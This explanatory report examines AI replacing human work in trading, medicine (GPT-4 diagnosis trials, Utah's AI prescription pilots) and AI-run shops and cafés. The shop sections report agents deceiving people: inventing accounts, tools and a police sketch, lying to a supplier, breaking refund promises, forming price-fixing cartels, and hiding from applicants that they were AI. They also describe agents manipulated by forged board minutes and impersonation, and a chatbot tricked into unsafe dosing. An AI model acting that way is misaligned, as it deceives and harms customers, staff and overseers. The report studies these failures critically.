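In July 2012, Knight's staff installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code reused the switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a colleague to check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server turned on Power Peg. The function no longer had a counter, so it kept trading after it had filled the orders.

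Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The trades involved 397 million shares and left the firm owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost over $460 million.

People had several chances to stop this. From about 8 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't usually read messages of that type. After the market opened at 9.30, senior employees could see a huge position building up in one account but couldn't tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

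The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit might have stopped the trading almost at once. No supervisor could have reacted that quickly, but human supervision could have prevented the loss beforehand. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed that it had missed a server.

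Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was almost 40 times the penalty, which suggests that the risk of losing its own money can be a stronger incentive for a firm than a fine. But neither risk led Knight to install the controls in time. After one of its desks accidentally traded on test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed only that fault.

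### The work that people still do

People still have authority over trading programs, but they have given up influence over nearly all individual trades. They decide what a program is for, how much it may lose and when to disconnect it, and the program then sends thousands of orders that nobody sees until afterwards. If a person had to approve each order, the program would be too slow to compete, so firms have to supervise it through limits set in advance. The EU also requires firms to test algorithms on systems separate from the live market, according to the FCA Handbook. Knight's technicians, by contrast, were looking for the fault while the orders were going out.

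People still help design fast trading systems. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, undersea cables and rooftops near exchanges among the things firms buy to win races, but they consider skilled people perhaps the most important. In that sense, the races are contests between teams of engineers. Price-time priority does not protect engineers from being replaced, however, because a fast algorithm earns the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

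Speed matters less in decisions about where to invest capital. An investor who is right about a company's next ten years loses very little by being a fifth of a second late, perhaps the 50p that races add to the cost of trading £10,000 of shares. The London data can't show whether people make these decisions better than machines, because they measure how quickly firms responded to news, not how well anyone judged a company.

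Liability depends least on human ability. The law requires a registered firm and a chief executive's signature however well the program performs, although some American bills would let an AI agent run a company. A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer understands the system. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" for complying with the market access rule, but the rule required certification that the firm's controls did comply. The chief executive didn't notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake.

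## Licensed doctors and accurate machines

Exchanges let a program trade as long as a registered firm is responsible for it. Medicine is stricter, because whoever does the work must hold a licence, and no American state issues one to software, however good its results are. This rule did patients little harm while doctors were clearly better than machines at diagnosis, but doctors no longer have a clear lead on written test cases. Whether patients would gain from a looser rule depends on how much a doctor adds to a machine's answer and how much of medicine a written case leaves out. Utah is testing a looser rule on real patients by letting AI systems handle prescription renewals, under a plan that reduces doctors' checks in stages.

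### Doctors and GPT-4 on written cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The markers did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4.

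Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and doctors without it had 74. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on the same cases, and its median score was 92 per cent. Its estimated lead over the unassisted doctors was 16 points, but the interval ran from 2 to 30, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

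The trial can't show why doctors who could use the AI scored so far below the AI alone. They may have written poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that nobody tested these explanations. It also treats the 2-point difference as a failure to find a benefit, not proof that there was none, because the confidence interval still allows a modest one.

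GPT-4's 92 per cent also depended partly on people's work. Doctors had already questioned and examined the patients, ordered the tests and decided which findings to record, and the researchers had refined their prompt. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors use a machine than of how capable machines are now.

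Language models may help doctors more with choosing a treatment than with diagnosing a disease. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of this research, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The review cautions that the two trials' results may differ because of their tasks or scoring, and it considers both trials indirect evidence about real care.

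### When a doctor should overrule a machine

The diagnostic trial fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people alone, machines alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Malone's business school, MIT Sloan, reports that combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the machine and those that involved creating something. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, the machine alone was right 73 per cent of the time. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, cites this experiment as a case where giving people the final decision made the results worse.

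Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of the experiments could have used language models like those doctors have now. The later management trial shows that a language model can improve a doctor's work. This is consistent with the pooled result, because the doctor and the model together may still do worse than the model alone, as with the insurance handler.

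Suppose a doctor and a machine both judge whether patients have pneumonia. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 63 (0.9 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 3 (0.1 × 0.3). They disagree in the other 34. The machine is right in 27 of these (0.9 × 0.3) and the doctor in 7 (0.1 × 0.7), or about 21 per cent of the disagreements.

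If the doctor insists on her own answer every time, the pair gets 70 cases right. If she always defers, it gets 90. If she could overrule the machine in exactly the 7 cases where she is right, it would get 97. Let *c* be the share of those 7 cases in which she overrules the machine, and *s* the share of the other 27. The number of correct answers is then

90 + 7*c* − 27*s*.

She improves the result only if *c* is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times *s*. Overruling the machine in 5 of the 7 cases and 3 of the 27 would raise the total to 92, but overruling it in 5 of the 7 and 9 of the 27 would lower the total to 86.

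Her general skill does not justify overruling the machine. Even if she were right 80 per cent of the time, she would be right in only 8 of 26 disagreements. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the less accurate one is always more likely to be wrong. To overrule the machine sensibly, she needs to know something about the particular case, such as that the blood result belongs to another patient, and that evidence has to be strong enough to overcome odds of 27 to 7 against her.

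The assumption that their errors are independent also matters. If the machine failed only in cases the doctor also got wrong, they would disagree in 20 cases and she would be wrong in all of them. If they never failed on the same case, they would disagree in 40, she would be right in 10 of those, and always choosing correctly between them would give 100 correct answers. Real errors probably overlap partly, because some cases are hard for everyone. A doctor who can examine the patient is more likely to make different mistakes from the machine than one who reads the same file.

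AI tools can also find facts that a doctor doesn't have. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the innovation chief at University of Utah Health, described a tool that searched a young patient's long medical record and found that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac arrest before age 40. Hotaling confirmed this with the patient, who was then treated for a dangerous heart rhythm. One success described by a hospital's own innovation chief can't show how often such tools help. But the division of labour makes sense, because the tool read more than a busy surgeon could and the surgeon checked the finding before anyone acted on it.

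### Licences, prescriptions and lawsuits

Even a machine that made no mistakes would face legal barriers. American states decide who may practise medicine and what each profession may do. Federal law requires a prescription for many drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions.

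Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to sign agreements with companies under which the state temporarily stops enforcing particular rules against them. The companies don't receive medical licences. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, such agreements don't change federal law or the professional standard of care.

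Utah's pilots therefore depend on the FDA not intervening. When the first one began, the agency declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, the FDA's former chief lawyer, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it has over medical marijuana, or might step in later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July 2026, the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported.

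A federal bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, would give AI prescribing a firmer legal basis. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced it in the U.S. Congress in January 2025. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. In April 2026 LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors, and the bill tracker Modern Action still lists its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest step. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

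Malpractice law is a different kind of barrier. Patients injured by a careless doctor can sue, and the doctor normally carries insurance. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first pilot, took out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. Yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient renewing one drug a month at Doctronic's price of $4 would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200.

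The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to lawsuits. This seems right, because if a company could take over a doctor's work without the liability, its machine would have a price advantage unrelated to accuracy.

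### Utah's prescription pilot

A patient who wants to renew a prescription through Doctronic proves her identity and confirms that she is in Utah. The AI system checks her earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It then recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs for chronic conditions excludes controlled substances and injections.

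Before the launch, Doctronic compared its system with human clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The system's treatment plan matched the clinicians' in 99.2 per cent of them. But its diagnosis matched in only about four cases out of five, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The treatment plans usually matched even when the diagnoses differed, which suggests that many of these cases called for much the same treatment and that agreement on treatment was an easy test to pass. Urgent care also differs from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

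Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the system would work alone. By April, officials were describing a slower handover in three phases, set out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Doctors first approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then review each renewal soon after the system issues it, and finally check a random sample. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

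Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. The second doctor approved about two-thirds of these renewals, bringing the share approved by at least one doctor to 97 per cent. When the system referred a patient instead of renewing, doctors thought it overly cautious 31 per cent of the time.

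These figures are encouraging, but they measure agreement between Doctronic's system and Doctronic's own doctors. The sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the doctor could both approve the wrong drug, and this would count as a success. In the terms of the pneumonia example, reviewers who work from the machine's notes share some of its errors.

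In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, and that without one patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Because the board's role is advisory, the state could refuse, and it did so the next day, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

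The board's argument is stronger against the later phases than against the first. But its complaint about being left out was reasonable, and the state later set up a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body for internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

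On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The app grades the acne from photographs of the face and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. At first, two physicians review each prescription before the app sends it. Later they review each one after it is sent, and in the last phase they need to check only 10 per cent.

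Nolla can't move to the next phase unless its app matches the reviewing doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and never misses a condition that should have stopped the prescription. Doctronic's 91 per cent at first review would fall short, although the two systems do different work. Holland & Knight notes that each AI prescription carries the identification number of the doctor who oversees it. Even in the last phase, a pharmacist can therefore trace the prescription to a licensed doctor, who may never have looked at it.

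### What an examination adds

The most persuasive argument for requiring a doctor is that some relevant facts are not in the patient's file. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, quotes the objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, while a pharmacist can. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that if a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, the clinician has to work out whether the drug is to blame.

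Utah's AI office largely accepts this. The office explains in its memorandum that the pilot relies on a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. That record doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a recent pregnancy. The office also concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

Its defence is that ordinary care often falls short of the same standard. Doctors who cover for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can extend some prescriptions in an emergency based only on the dispensing history. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the machine with an ideal doctor. But a pharmacist at least sees the customer, and the office says the comparison with ordinary care is not a complete defence of Doctronic.

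As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list, and requiring regular doctor visits and laboratory tests for patients on certain blood thinners. Such rules keep the examination where it matters most without requiring a doctor for every renewal. They also show that the original list was too broad, even though clinical experts had reviewed it before the launch.

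### Rare failures and missed treatment

Some dangers are too rare for a small pilot to reveal. If the true rate of serious harm in one class of drug were 1.2 per cent, doctors reviewing 250 renewals would still find no harm about 5 per cent of the time (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without harm. Checking only one renewal in ten makes rare faults even harder to find, because a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear in the sample only about once per 100,000 renewals.

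A faulty program can also harm more patients than a careless doctor, because the fault can reach everyone who uses it. In March 2026 security researchers reported that they had tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, and the Utah system has some separate safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor was approving every renewal, so that record is weak evidence of how safe the system would be alone.

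Requiring a doctor also harms some patients, though less visibly, because nobody reports an incident when a patient runs out of pills. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for a first appointment. It also cites research that links failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. But his figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them much. The state has no robust evidence yet that the pilot improves anyone's health, because it postponed most measurements of health to later phases.

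Utah could learn more by randomly assigning willing patients to an AI renewal or an ordinary clinic, then comparing their blood pressure, missed doses and hospital admissions. Patients now choose Doctronic for themselves, and the AI office acknowledges that this may bias the results. A random comparison would also test the doctors' argument. Everyone who signed the licensing board's letter was a physician or physician assistant, and members of both professions have an interest in keeping prescriptions to licence holders. They may still be right about safety, but their interest is a reason to want evidence from someone other than them or the company.

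Payment rules will also affect how widely machines are adopted. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, including programs that interpret heart traces and scan retinas. Medicare normally pays for a clinician's work in each patient encounter, whereas an autonomous program costs very little each time it runs. Holland & Knight warns that paying for every use could therefore increase use and spending without a clear benefit to patients.

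State leaders in Utah told FOX 13 they had not yet decided which clinical decisions AI should never make. Margaret Busse, who runs the state's commerce department, said she always wants a person involved somewhere. Her condition would allow a doctor to check only one acne prescription in ten, after the pharmacy has received it.

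## Shops and offices run by AI agents

Managing a shop usually requires no professional qualification, so a company can give the job to an AI agent, as long as the company signs the contracts and covers the losses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, have been trying this since 2025. Their agents can find suppliers, set prices and choose staff. But the shop and the café that Andon Labs opened to the public in 2026 were still losing money in the latest reports.

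### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

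Claudius lost money. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for sensitive items, but it ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could get it for free. It lost the most on metal cubes, buying a lot of them after an employee jokingly asked for one, then pricing them below cost. One customer questioned the point of a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would stop issuing discount codes, but started again within days.

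By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and their sales totaled more than $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

Anthropic's shop did better in a second phase, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and expanded to New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on that phase, shows that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, so nobody can tell how much the new models helped. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before replying to a request, and considers this one of the most effective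 changes. Prices went up and waits got longer, but Claudius could keep more of its promises.

Giving Claudius a manager helped less. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, which made it a poor check on Claudius's decisions. An agent with a separate job, designing T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful than Seymour.

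Claudius's work also became easier because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing it for bargains. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* had not tired of this when Anthropic let them test the system. One gave the shop agent forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's power to approve spending. Futurism reported that the agents, which started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business ended in financial ruin. The agents would therefore probably have coped less well with determined strangers than their profits in Anthropic's offices suggest.

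### A simulated year of business

Offices differ too much for a fair comparison between models, so Andon Labs also built a simulation called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model has to deal with late deliveries, hostile suppliers and customers demanding refunds, all without outside help. Its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs.

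Newer models have scored higher, though scores remain low. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a later test where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That average isn't directly comparable with the earlier balances because competition changes the task.

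Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about eight times what Opus 4.6 made. No one ran the simulated business for a year to produce this figure. If the true figure is even half that, these models were still far behind a good human manager, even in a simulation that leaves out physical problems such as theft and broken equipment.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

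Andon Labs gave its next two agents larger budgets and human employees. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for the shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. They then gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, which included books, snacks and many candles, and directed two employees, later three.

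After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report. If the rent came out of Luna's account, it would account for $30,000 of the loss, and a human manager would have had to pay it too. But Luna clearly caused some of the other problems. It approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them each time not to worry. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop in the mornings, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

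The staff may well prefer a lenient manager, and Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, found it promising that Luna put their well-being first. It's less clear that Luna weighed their well-being against anything else, since a manager who never refuses a request is not really making decisions. An SFGate reporter found no customers in the shop in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

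The café opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and used up more than $16,000 of its budget, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon Labs hoped that this was mostly due to setup costs.

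The café had not recovered by November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days its revenue only covers the fees for running the model, and sometimes it falls short of that. Those fees are probably not the main problem, because a human manager would cost far more. Ten sales at $6 each would bring in $60, which wouldn't cover a barista's pay for the day under a human manager either.

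### Hiring a barista

Mona's first hires show how Andon Labs divides the work between the agent and people. Mona worked out that the café needed a barista and advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn. One applicant, Grzelczak, saw the advertisement on 1 April and thought it was a joke. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Mona interviewed him for 30 minutes and gave him the job. Up to this point, the agent had done everything a human manager would have, including choosing between the applicants.

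Mona can't be the employer in an employment contract, because an employer has to be a legal person. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer of the San Francisco shop's staff and guarantees their pay. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian-language article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Andon Labs also signed the lease for the Stockholm café before giving the premises to Mona, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, a post by its co-founder, lukaspetersson. Under bills to let an AI agent run a company, the agent could manage the business, but a legal person would still have to sign its contracts.

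At the Stockholm café run by Mona, an AI agent, the baristas do all the physical work. They make the coffee and serve the customers, and they also tell Mona about things it can't see. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account from Andon Labs of the first week of stocking the café, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. The baristas now display Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they call the "Hall of Shame".

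So Andon Labs kept formal authority over hiring, while Mona had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. This arrangement can leave applicants unsure whom they are dealing with. Luna didn't always tell candidates in San Francisco that it was an AI, and one candidate remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off. Employees can at least take grievances to the company, which wrote in its blog post launching the shop that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

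Less is known about how often people at Andon Labs change the agents' other decisions. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, the shop's agent wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. It was replying to a request for logs that separated its decisions from people's. Those logs would be better evidence, since agents like this one have often given false accounts of their own work.

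### Four kinds of failure

Some of the failures began when an agent acted on something untrue. In Project Vend's first phase, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and discussed restocking with an imaginary employee of Andon Labs. It later claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Newer models still make such mistakes, though less bizarre ones. In 2025 an agent running on GPT-5 described a tool it didn't have for filling Amazon shopping carts, then invented details when an employee asked for them. In 2026 Luna offered to send an employee money through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account. Better procedures could help, because a manager can check a claim about an account or a tool against a list.

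Agents also gave in to customers too easily. During a "happy hour" in 2025, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 with the credit he was buying. Anthropic suspects this happens because training models to be helpful makes them act more like friends than shopkeepers.

Human approval reliably protected against this when money was about to leave the business. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The company lost nothing because a person has to make the final purchase, and no order went through. A human reviewer also stopped an e-mail in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a vending machine business. But approving purchases doesn't prevent an agent from giving away stock the business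 already owns, or from letting all its employees take the same day off.

Of the agents' failures, record keeping has most clearly reduced losing track of stock and money. Once Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, it had the figure it needed to avoid selling at a loss. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona forgets having placed it.

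A newer model won't necessarily remember more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than expected for a newer model. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor. This filled its memory faster, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often. A stock list that the agent must consult before every order would probably help the café more than a model that thinks longer.

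Newer models and better procedures have not steadily reduced breaches of law and policy. In Project Vend's second phase, Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* describes how Mona sent the Swedish police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen to support its application for outdoor seating. Luna posted an employee's salary in a Slack channel that others could read.

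These look like the mistakes of a manager who doesn't know the rules. In the simulation, more capable models have broken rules they evidently knew. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it, because "every dollar matters". Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and repeated only one of their abuses, price-fixing. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

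Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also broke 11 truces with its competitors and refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. The simulation's instructions have told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so these results may reflect the instructions as much as the models. A human manager given the same orders might also form cartels. Still, Luna excused every late arrival while Opus 5 refused nearly every refund, so making an agent less lenient does not necessarily make it a good manager. Requiring approval for purchases would not stop a cartel, because the agents arrange it by e-mail.

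### Office tasks with a clear end

Much of a manager's work consists of short computer tasks, such as filling in a form or updating a customer's record. AI agents are better at these than at running a business like the café, which was losing customers. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model can operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, and OpenAI was testing its own products.

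The two findings are compatible because a business strings many tasks together. Suppose a manager's job involves five tasks, each of which depends on the one before, and the agent completes each with a probability of 0.726. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent completes all five with a probability of 0.726^5, or about 0.20. An employee who notices each failure and gets the agent to try again could raise that figure a great deal. The baristas do roughly this when they send back an order.

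Real jobs are also less clearly defined than tests of computer use, which set the task and define success in advance. Nobody told Mona that eggs need a stove, or that the number of customers mattered more that week than the supply of napkins. Much of a manager's skill lies in noticing which task needs doing, and a list of set tasks doesn't test that skill.

### The missing human manager

None of the live trials included a human manager with the same budget, premises and staff, so the losses alone don't prove that people are better at the job. New cafés often lose money at first, and a person might also have struggled to cover $7,500 a month in rent by selling candles. The agents' individual decisions are stronger evidence. Few competent managers would approve leave that closes the shop, or sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and an agent that has to rely on its employees to prevent such errors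 is probably less capable than an ordinary shop manager.

The results also call for caution because Andon Labs ran or helped to run nearly all of these businesses, and its main customers are AI developers, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Anthropic was testing its own models. Neither company has hidden embarrassing results, though such results also make good publicity. Some customers come because a machine is in charge and others come to trick it, so sales may not reflect what the same shop would earn with a human owner. The founders told Observer that they opened the shop to test the agent, not to chase retail margins, so they may have been slower to correct its mistakes than an owner living off the profits would be.

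Andon Labs plans to keep the San Francisco shop open for the three years of its lease. If it replaced Luna's model from time to time and kept the rent, stock budget and approval rules the same, it could at least separate the effect of a newer model from that of better procedures. Putting a person in charge for a few months, with the same card and staff, would allow a comparison between an AI and a human manager, which none of these trials has made.

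## Bills that would let an AI agent run a company

Andon Labs signs the leases and employment contracts for its shop and café because the agents that manage them aren't legal persons. Delaware and Argentina are considering bills that would let an AI agent run a company, which would be a legal person and could sign for itself. Delaware's draft wouldn't require anyone to show that the agent manages a business as well as a person would. Andon Labs' agents in San Francisco and Stockholm might find it hard to meet that standard. A harder question is who would pay the people such a company harms. Limited liability, which caps an owner's losses at the money they put into a company, already leaves some victims unpaid. Courts can at least punish the human managers of an ordinary company, but a company run by an AI agent might not have any.

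### Companies without members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could already control a company in the United States. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. In his scenario, a founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's output, transfers some money and a server to the company, and resigns. The company still exists, but nobody owns it and the program controls its property.

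One obstacle is a model statute, adopted by many states, that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. But the statute lists the rules that an operating agreement can't override, and Bayern pointed out that the 90-day rule isn't on the list. If a state required a member, the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

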